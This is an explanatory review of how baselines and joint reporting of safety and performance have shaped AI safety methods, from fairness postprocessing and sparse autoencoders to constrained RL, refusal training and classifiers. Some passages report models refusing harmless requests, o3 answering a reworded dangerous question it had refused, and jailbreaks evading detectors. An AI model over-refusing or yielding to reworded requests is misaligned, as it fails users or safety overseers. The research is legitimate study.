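Fairness research also reports accuracy together with the difference in error rates between groups of people. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed a simple method called postprocessing. For example, if a lender's model gives each applicant a risk score, postprocessing sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group so that the error rates match. Hundreds of later papers claimed to do better. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested such claims and found two common errors in the comparisons.

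One error was to show postprocessing at its strictest point. The measure of unfairness is the smallest *r* for which

|P(accept | group *a*, outcome *y*) − P(accept | group *b*, outcome *y*)| ≤ *r*

holds for every pair of groups and for both outcomes, such as repaying and defaulting. Papers usually applied postprocessing with *r* = 0, or exact equality, while their own methods left some difference. The cause may have been quite mundane, since popular software packages had no efficient way to do approximate postprocessing.

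The other error was to compare methods that started from unequal models. Suppose a new method starts with a model that is 82% accurate and ends at 80% after making it fairer, while postprocessing starts with a model at 79% and ends at 78%, with the same *r*. The new method looks better by two points, even though it lowered accuracy by two points and postprocessing lowered it by only one.

Cruz and Hardt make the methods comparable with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model that some method has made fairer, keep its risk scores, and choose new thresholds for each group that make it as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. This lets them see how good the underlying model was. They can then apply postprocessing to the same scores and compare both results at the same *r*.

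They trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios on six datasets, mostly from a US census survey, to predict outcomes such as income or employment. For each scenario, they used 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including some with no fairness method, and trained 50 versions of each combination with randomly chosen settings. From each scenario's 1,000 models, they picked the one that was most accurate after unprocessing, then postprocessed it to every level of *r* in steps of 0.01.

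On held-out test data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness. The other models even had an advantage in tuning, because postprocessing has no settings to tune. One of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

A theorem from 2016 helps explain the result. If a model's risk scores are close to the best possible predictions, then postprocessing them by choosing thresholds is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Standard algorithms probably produce such scores on data in tables, like census records. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where postprocessing might do worse. They could include only fairness methods with usable software, and Hardt was judging a method he had helped invent. Postprocessing also requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, which may be impossible, or unacceptable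 to some users.

Cruz and Hardt released software for approximate postprocessing to make a fair comparison easier. They also cite earlier studies that found weak baselines or overstated progress in search engines, recommender systems and image generation.

A robust image classifier still recognises an image after an attacker has made tiny changes designed to fool it. Inventors of these defences usually chose the attacks for their own tests, and a weak attack makes any defence look strong, much as a weak baseline makes a new method look good. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein ran a common set of attacks on many published defences, and most proved less robust than their inventors had reported. Croce, Hein and others then set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the same attacks for every entry.

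### Sparse autoencoders against simple rivals

The clearest case of baselines affecting which safety methods researchers build comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as a place or an intention to deceive, so that they can detect the concept by watching the feature or steer the model by turning the feature up. The autoencoder learns its features without labelled examples, and another model writes a description of each one.

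*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs against simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the detection test, a method must identify the passages that contain a concept. Its score is the chance that it rates a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. In the steering test, the model must answer an ordinary request while bringing in the concept. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

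| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (instructions in words) | 0.929 | **0.894** |
| LoRA (light retraining on examples) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | **0.942** | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means takes the model's average activity on texts with a concept and subtracts its average activity on texts without it. It needs only 144 labelled examples per concept, and it beat the SAEs on both tests. Even a program that counts words detected concepts better than an SAE feature chosen by its description.

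The table also shows that a method's results depend heavily on which version researchers test. The SAE's detection score rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when researchers can use the same labelled examples to choose the feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic descriptions explain part of the weak result. But better detection didn't lead to better steering, so the descriptions can't explain all of it.

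Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released the ones that AxBench used. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported a test of SAEs on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous text in capital letters. They expected SAEs to do well because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

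Instead, a linear probe, a standard classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did best on the new examples. It scored over 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

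The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority and turned to other projects, such as studying models trained to deceive. This is stronger evidence that comparisons shape research than most of what exists for leaderboards, because the researchers explained the decision themselves. They based it on more than one comparison, though, citing their own test, AxBench, other negative results, known faults in SAEs and a shortage of convincing successes. They also noticed that linear probes, the baseline, could already monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute, which made probes a promising safety tool too.

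Another team tried harder to find a task where SAEs would outperform other methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary detection methods gave no consistent improvement. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say they "really wanted SAEs to win". They repeatedly saw promising results, but the advantage disappeared when they looked for a stronger baseline. If they had stopped looking earlier, they could have published a positive result.

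### The defenders' replies

Defenders of SAEs argue that the critics tested the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to what a model reads from features that affect what it writes. A feature can be active whenever a text mentions baseball but do little to make the model talk about baseball, so researchers should choose steering features by their effect on the output.

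*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with topic tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several of the sites, SAE steering then came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting still did better.

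Their comparison also has a baseline problem. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAEs were steering towards topics that Jørgensen and Hansen had selected. Prompting improved on the new topics too, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved as well. The result shows that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but not that SAEs match LoRA.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is a fair baseline for someone who only wants a model to mention baseball. But people steer models by changing their internals partly because users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. AxBench tested ordinary requests, so it doesn't show which method works best when a user is determined to do that.

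The linear probe baseline needs labelled examples, so it finds only what researchers already know to look for. SAEs might reveal something nobody had thought of, as happened in DeepMind's own test. An SAE feature that responded to question marks showed that only the harmless training requests contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. A table of detection scores does not reflect this benefit of SAEs, although other researchers have found such errors with simpler tools.

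Research on SAEs in 2026 had mixed results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. In other tests, partly random SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. In August, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported better steering from combining similar features, and in September, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposed a way to predict which features can steer a model before trying them. None of this work has made SAEs a better way to control a model than prompting. They are most useful in research, for exploring a model or tracking down an unexplained failure. Even Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products.

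### When a strong baseline is too much to ask

If every new method had to beat the best existing one, researchers might abandon ideas that need years of work. The existing method has usually had that work already, and it may keep improving without any more. On AxBench, the average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAEs stayed at about 0.17. Researchers developing a new steering method therefore have to catch up with a method that improves whenever companies train better models.

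A failure on one task may also be weak evidence about the next. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental fault in SAEs from a fixable one, and they mention a fairly small change in training that substantially reduced two known faults. In their own test, they would have considered an SAE promising even if it only came close to the baseline, provided it worked in a genuinely different way, so by their standard a young method can lose to the baseline and still deserve more work.

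But a low bar also causes problems. In fairness research, it let hundreds of papers claim to improve on a method that, at least on tabular data, was already about as good as any of theirs. Smith and colleagues suspect that interpretability researchers put too much effort into SAEs before checking whether they were useful.

Much of the conflict disappears if reviewers require authors to include a strong, well-tuned baseline but don't require them to beat it. Readers can then see how far behind a new method is, and its inventors can argue that it does something the baseline can't. If reviewers treat scoring below the baseline as a failure, authors have a reason to leave out the strong baseline or tune it poorly, for example by running it with a clip of 0.3.

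## Which safety methods has joint reporting favoured, and how strong is the evidence?

Google DeepMind's researchers said they turned away from sparse autoencoders partly because the method performed poorly against a simple baseline. Reported results may also have led to the next project in four other lines of work: constrained training for robots, preference training for language models, classifiers that screen a model's conversations, and training that replaces refusals with limited answers. In each, researchers reported a safety result together with the performance lost or money spent to achieve it, and a method with a better trade-off followed.

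### From CPO to PID control

Joshua Achiam led the invention of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 and then helped build Safety Gym. In Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the cost threshold, while simpler Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it. Achiam writes in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and inspired work in a different direction.

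CPO came with a theoretical guarantee of nearly meeting the constraint at every update, but it failed to do so in almost every Safety Gym environment. The test wasn't entirely fair to CPO, because the team left out a failure predictor that the original version had used and tuned all the methods by hand. Achiam, who invented CPO, still accepted the result. CPO controls an estimate of the cost, calculated from recent data, and he blames errors in that estimate because it stayed within the limit while the real cost didn't.

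The next project, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel published in 2020, addressed the main weakness of Lagrangian methods, the swings in cost during training. Those methods set the weight to a running total of past excess cost, an approach engineers call integral control. The total keeps growing even when the cost is already falling fast, so the weight is far too high by the time the agent becomes safe.

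A PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I *I* + K_D ∂).

Δ is the latest cost minus the threshold, *I* is the running total of Δ, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost is falling. Each K value sets the strength of one term. The proportional term raises the weight as soon as the cost exceeds the threshold and fades as the cost comes down. If the cost is rising quickly, the derivative term can act before the cost reaches the threshold. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

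The hypothetical robot that chose only its speed can show the difference. It originally jumped to the best speed for each weight, but a real policy needs many updates to adapt. Suppose the robot instead moves a fifth of the way from its current speed to the best speed in each round, with the threshold still at 25.

| Round | Cost with integral term only (K_I = 0.04) | Cost with proportional term added (K_P = 0.1) |
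|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 23.7 |
| 15 | 22.6 | 24.6 |
| 20 | 27.7 | 25.0 |

The proportional term had a similar effect in Safety Gym. A larger K_I also removed the swings in cost, but it made the weight jump between extremes and lowered the agent's return. Achiam and the other researchers compared the total excess cost during training with the final return. With the proportional term, some agents achieved combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method couldn't reach at any setting.

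Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID control needs careful tuning for each task. Their method also estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, such as noise or a changing policy. It uses a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls gradually towards the threshold. They prove that the ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods are special cases of theirs. The largest reductions they report are 74% in the rate of violations and 67% in average cost.

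Achiam's account is clear evidence that a benchmark changed somebody's next project. But some of the same people worked on CPO, Safety Gym and PID control, so it shows how researchers responded to their own results rather than how a leaderboard influences a field. The PID chapter also gives simplicity as a reason, because CPO needs a slow search at every update. CPO remained in use despite the poor result. Other researchers had extended it by 2020, and papers still use it as a baseline in 2026.

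### The alignment tax in language models

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early example of a language model whose developers measured an alignment tax and then changed the training to reduce it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to train the language model towards answers the reward model scored highly. People preferred the resulting model's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation.

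The team's remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes in some of GPT-3's original training. It maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*))] + γ E[log π(*z*)].

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*. The β term penalises the model π for moving away from π₀, the model before this stage. In the last term, *z* is text of the kind GPT-3 was trained on, and γ sets how much weight the objective gives to still predicting such text well. Plain PPO has γ = 0.

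PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the tests without making people like the answers less. It beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on translation and two reading tests. Increasing β, the weight on the KL penalty, was a simpler remedy but worked less well.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they want a low alignment tax because a tax gives people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models, and "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They also report that training their largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3.

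The reported performance loss explains why OpenAI chose PPO-ptx over plain PPO, but not why preference training caught on, since the method also made a much better product. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and also preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was no better on bias. When asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

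The question arose again with models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples used a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, used long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

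| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | **63.4** | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | **0.8** |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The short examples may have taught it to think briefly about everything. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but removed only half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

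The safety figures are rough. One of the questions that Huang and colleagues present as harmful asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, so some of the apparent safety gain may come from refusing harmless questions. One of the three reasoning tests has only 30 questions. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce that improvement.

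Later papers aim to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including new sets of safety examples and a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses several rewards that a program can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

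*SAVeR²* defines the tax as the drop in reasoning accuracy from the model as it was just before safety training. This attributes the whole loss to whichever training comes last. In the table above, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers by 43.7 points, which is also a harm. Tu and colleagues do count harms in that direction, describing a tax on training with checkable rewards that includes overconfidence, poorer instruction following and a greater risk of leaking private information through long reasoning. A results table that starts with the finished reasoning model leaves these harms out, so only safety training appears to have a downside.

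### Cheaper classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers check a model's conversations and block dangerous ones, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype resisted thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the updated version needed 23.7% more computing, and presents both figures as drawbacks that the next system reduces.

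*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes that system. A lightweight classifier checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Suppose the first check takes 1 unit of compute, the second takes 50, and 2% of conversations go on to the second. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per conversation, compared with 50 for running the second check on everything. The system also uses linear probes, the simple detectors that beat sparse autoencoders in DeepMind's test.

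| | 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38 points more on harmless queries | 0.05% of real traffic |
| Computing cost | 23.7% more | 40 times less than a single expensive classifier |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The 0.38-point figure is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, whereas 0.05% is the refusal rate on real traffic. The factor of 40 compares the new system with the same team's one-stage classifier, so dividing 23.7% by 40 would not give the new overhead. Refusals probably still fell a great deal, since on a million harmless queries an increase of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 extra refusals and a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 in total.

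The developers clearly worked to improve the numbers they had published. *Constitutional Classifiers++* says the system had to meet strict limits on false alarms and computing before it could be deployed. But Anthropic would have had the same reasons to cut both if it had never published either figure, because it pays for the computing and loses customers who get tired of refusals.

### From refusing to giving a limited answer

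OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company changed this for GPT-5. Models trained to refuse decide whether to comply by judging the user's apparent intent. GPT-5's predecessor, o3, refused one wording of a dangerous question but fully answered a more neutral wording that asked for the same information. In fields such as virology, safety policy writers also had to choose between refusing legitimate users and risking dangerous answers.

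The new training scores each answer from 0 to 1 on helpfulness (*h*) and on safety (*s*), and the reward is *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
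| General information within the rules | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detail than the rules allow | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.72** |

As with CARLA's driving score, multiplying the two keeps a model from getting a high score by doing well on only one of them. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that extra helpfulness makes up for a mild violation, which a strict constraint wouldn't allow. In this example, the safer answer wins only if the grader scores the violation below 0.67.

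Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT. The new model was safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusing model's.

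The new training also made the remaining failures less serious, which a table that only counted unsafe answers would not show. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, the share that could cause moderate or severe harm was 14.7% for GPT-5 and 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference, but severity also fell in the matched pair.

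Over-refusal was part of the reason for the change, and Yuan and colleagues cite research on it, but they put more emphasis on refusal training's failures when users hid their intent. They don't credit any particular ranking with prompting the change. They also note that Anthropic had already described training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were both within its rules and more helpful. The two competitors made similar changes within months of each other, which customer complaints may explain as well as a published score does. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering something constructive.

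### What the usual table has no room for

All four methods reduce the performance lost in making a system safe, with safety measured by quantities that developers can calculate and train against. Some safety problems, such as damage that nobody thought to list, have no such measure. Lagrangian methods can't handle this damage directly, because they need a signal that measures it during training.

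*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a test for such side effects. Its grid follows Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares and removing red dots. Fragile green patterns often lie nearby, and damaging them doesn't lower the agent's score. After the agent finishes, the test runs the board for another 1,000 steps, does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and measures how much the arrangement of green cells differs between the two.

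SafeLife reports a task score next to a safety score but rules out training on the safety score. Wainwright and Eckersley say that penalising an agent for disturbing green cells would easily teach it to leave them alone, but that this would be cheating, because a safe agent must avoid damage that nobody warned it about. An ordinary agent completed its tasks but caused large side effects, and a simple general penalty for changing things helped only in limited cases. A public leaderboard could weaken the test even if everyone followed the rule, because teams could keep whichever version happened to score best.

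AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, goes further in hiding the objective. In several of its small grids, the agent sees a reward that differs from a hidden score, which records what the designer wanted. One grid tests whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is there to punish it. Wainwright and Eckersley object that such grids are small and handmade, so an agent could pass them without learning anything general.

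Methods with formal guarantees raise a different difficulty because their main result is a proof. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start from a small region where a simple controller provably keeps a machine safe, such as when a drone is close to hovering. They train a backup policy to return there quickly. At each step, a final layer picks the action closest to the one the main policy proposed, choosing only from actions that would still let the backup policy return safely.

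In one test, a simulated drone has to follow a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres, although part of the loop is higher than that. Each method had ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. SAC is another standard training algorithm, and CBF-RL is an older method with a guarantee.

| Method | Safe episodes (%) | Worst violation (m) | Tracking error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a heavy penalty | 99.9 | 0.004 | 1.14 |
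| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6 | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| CPO | 70.0 | 2.41 | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL | **100** | **0** | 3.71 |
| New method | **100** | **0** | **0.59** |

Reporting the number of safe episodes and the worst violation is more informative than reporting an average cost, which could hide the heavily penalised agent's few failures. But even these measures don't show what a proof adds. In an easier lane-keeping test, the heavily penalised agent was also safe in all 10,000 episodes, which rules out, with 95% confidence, an average failure rate above about 3 in 10,000. The proof, by contrast, covers every starting point in the certified region.

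The proof also depends on assumptions that a results table doesn't show. The designer must know how the machine moves, and its motion must be free of random disturbances. The largest machine in the tests needed only ten numbers to describe its state, while Safety Gym's Doggo has twelve joints, whose angles and speeds alone would take 24. Yun and colleagues therefore also report how often the backup policy can recover from states relevant to the task (84%, up from 60% for a hand-designed one), the training time for the main drone policy (nearly 13 hours), and the time per decision (0.62 milliseconds). When they removed the safety layer from a drone, its share of safe episodes fell to zero.

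Researchers work on formal methods despite this poor fit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites 13 papers on formal methods when it introduces the main approaches, compared with 8 on the family that includes Lagrangian methods and 6 on the family that includes CPO. It also lists 9 papers on Lyapunov methods, some of which also offer guarantees. The reviewers chose these papers as examples and did not count everything published, but the citations don't support the idea that joint reporting has crowded out formal work.

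The review's five families of methods don't include work on side effects or hidden objectives, although it mentions AI Safety Gridworlds as a benchmark. The omission may only reflect the review's focus on constraints. Showing that this work is neglected would require comparing its papers, funding and citations over several years with those for constrained methods.

Achiam points to a limitation that all these tests share. Safety Gym, for example, can show whether a training method works but not whether a machine is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude stand-ins for real ones. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power identify hazards early, set safety requirements and study how the parts of a system interact. Researchers get no credit for good hazard analysis in a ranking of training methods, and Achiam thinks most AI safety researchers hardly know these engineering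 practices.

### Can a costly method protect anyone?

Ouyang and colleagues gave the best defence of joint reporting, which is that developers may not adopt a safety method that makes a model much less useful, and an unused method protects nobody. Publishing the loss of usefulness shows researchers what to fix. This appears to have helped in all four cases, since the later methods reduced usefulness less, and some were also safer.

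The argument is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a safeguard costs a service 2% of its yearly value and halves a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster as bad as losing 1,000 years of that value. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.05, or 5% of the yearly value, so the safeguard is worthwhile. Yet even without the safeguard, the service's records would show no disaster in 9,999 years out of 10,000. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its expected benefit is 0.5%, so it will probably decline to pay 2%. Publishing the cost won't change that decision and may help the developer justify it.

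Achiam notes that some disasters must not happen even once, and that the ordinary Lagrangian method swings too much to be used in such cases. PID control makes the swings smaller but doesn't guarantee that they stay below a limit. Where such a disaster is possible, a method proven to stay below the limit might be worth a large loss of reward, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

A safeguard can still reduce performance too much to be worth using. The example depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and a developer could defend a useless safeguard by inventing a figure for it. The reported performance loss is still useful, but it should appear next to an estimate of the harm the safeguard prevents.

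### What else could explain the pattern?

Developers had commercial reasons to reduce the performance lost to safety measures, even without published tables reporting the two together. Those reasons explain the three language model cases well, but they explain PID control less well because the Safety Gym robots weren't commercial products.

Ease of use is a better explanation there. Researchers can add a PID controller to existing training code with a few lines, whereas the method with a proof needs a model of the machine and a certified starting region. Simulators also matter, because researchers tend to work on problems they can test with available software, and the popular robot benchmarks supply a cost at every step. A simulator that supplied models of the machine instead might have led to more work on proofs, even with the same style of results table.

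The choice of cases also favours joint reporting, because all four projects went on to produce a better method. If a poor result in a joint table led a doctoral student to drop a promising idea, there is probably no paper about it. Researchers also write introductions to persuade readers that their method solves a known problem, so citing an earlier method's drawbacks doesn't prove that those drawbacks prompted the project.

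An experiment could separate the effect of reporting from these other causes. Competition organisers could give every team the same simulator, computing budget and prize money, and randomly assign teams to be ranked on performance alone, on performance and safety in separate columns, or on a single score combining the two. They would record which methods the teams chose and test every entry on hazards that no ranking had included. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of teams working on safety, they would need about 93 teams under each ranking. Few competitions are that large, and one lasting a few months couldn't show what happens to a research agenda over ten years.

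A cheaper study would follow benchmarks that change their rules. Researchers could compare the methods submitted before and after the change with those submitted to a similar benchmark that kept its rules. If the share of safety methods rose from 20% to 35% where the rules changed and from 20% to 30% where they didn't, the rule change would account for about 5 percentage points, assuming both shares would otherwise have changed by the same amount. CARLA introduced a new formula in March 2025, which seemed to offer a good opportunity for such a study, but its official test server was inactive a year later.

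## Which evaluation standards have been proposed, and would they change the incentives?

Researchers have proposed many rules for reporting safety results. Some require only an extra column in a table, while others take weeks of computing. A rule improves the incentives only if it makes it harder to present a worse method as a better one and somebody checks that people follow it.

### Harm that a final average hides

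Two robots can have the same cost at the end of training even though one did far more damage along the way. Safety Gym's cost rate covers all of training but can hide large swings. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues instead measure cumulative violation. They take the amount by which cost exceeds the threshold at each point in training, or zero if it doesn't, then average these amounts and divide by the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25 and an agent spends half its training at a cost of 50 and half at zero. Its average cost is 25, which looks acceptable, but its cumulative violation is 0.5.

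On the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid must stay under a speed limit, three of the four methods tracked exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four finished within it. Measuring these violations takes little extra work, because researchers can calculate them from training curves they already have.

Researchers can also report more than an average when they test the finished agent. Yun and colleagues reported the share of safe episodes and the worst violation for their drones. Comparing worst violations is fair only if every method gets the same number of test episodes, because a team that tests less will tend to report a milder worst case for the same robot.

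A stricter proposal is to aim for no violations at all. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that a limit on an episode's total cost suits things like energy use but not accidents. It instead limits the expected future cost at every step, with later costs weighted less. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 100 steps counts as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This is above the paper's limit of 0.1, so the agent has to start avoiding the collision now.

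They compared five safe methods, including a new one of their own, on six tasks with five training runs each. This table shows the results for a Safety Gym task in which a robot has to reach a goal.

| Method | Return | Unsafe steps in testing (%) | Unsafe steps in all of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (ignores cost) | **13.65** | 5.41 | 12.80 |
| Safety Layer | 13.64 | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Recovery RL | 12.24 | 4.06 | 6.40 |
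| Lagrangian | 12.28 | 2.47 | 4.31 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 9.66 | 1.84 | 3.97 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer (new) | 6.36 | **1.49** | **3.07** |

Under Safety Gym's usual limit of 2.5% unsafe steps, the Lagrangian method would rank first on return. Under a zero-violation rule, no method passes, and the new method comes closest, with about half the Lagrangian method's return. The zero-violation rule therefore favours its proposers' own method, though they also had a good reason for choosing it. Their method reached exactly zero violations on only one of the six tasks, balancing a pole on a cart.

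A robot that never moved would probably meet the zero-violation standard, so the standard also needs a minimum return. Meeting the zero-violation standard can also make a machine slower to act. The new method took 2.5 milliseconds to choose an action, five times as long as the Lagrangian method, because it corrects each action before carrying it out.

### Fairer comparisons between methods

Equal tuning means giving every method the same number of attempts to find good settings, as Cruz and Hardt did in their fairness study. The rule is simple but can require a lot of computing time. The tables for CRAX's test of ordinary training settings cover four methods and three tasks with three seeds each, for a total of 378 training runs of 300 million steps. These runs would take about two days on one graphics processor at the speed PPO reached on CRAX's robot-arm task, but more than two months at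 20,000 steps per second, roughly the highest speed that Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium.

The same speed makes it easier to use more seeds. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. A fixed number of seeds would still be too many for some tasks and too few for others. With ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±5% of the average on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. A better rule would be to add seeds until the interval is clearly smaller than the difference the paper claims.

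Testing a method at several cost thresholds gives a curve of reward against safety instead of a single result. Tomilin and colleagues did this for only one method, PPO-Lagrangian, at three thresholds. Doing it for every method would have tripled the computing. The extra computing is easier to justify when a paper recommends a method for general use than when an engineer already knows which threshold a machine must meet.

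All these rules still compare methods with each other, so a method can rank first without performing well. Ramanujam and colleagues add an absolute standard in SafeOR-Gym. A method solves a task to "reasonable optimality" if its reward is within 35% of the best possible and its violation is below 25. TRPO-Lagrangian came first in three environments, but two of these were factory-scheduling tasks that no method solved to this standard, which a ranking alone would not have shown. The standard requires a solver that can find the best possible reward, and few robot benchmarks have one.

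### Keeping capability out of the safety score

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that researchers ask how a safety method affects general capability as well as safety, and prefer methods that improve the balance between the two. The paper includes a questionnaire that covers, for example, how the work might speed up general capabilities. Authors can fill it in quickly, but they judge their own work.

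Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks and Mazeika, later made three recommendations for benchmarks:

- New safety tests should report their correlation with capability.
- Designers should look for safety properties that capability doesn't already predict.
- Developers should claim progress on safety only if safety improved more than capability would explain, and should keep checking whether old tests still separate the two.

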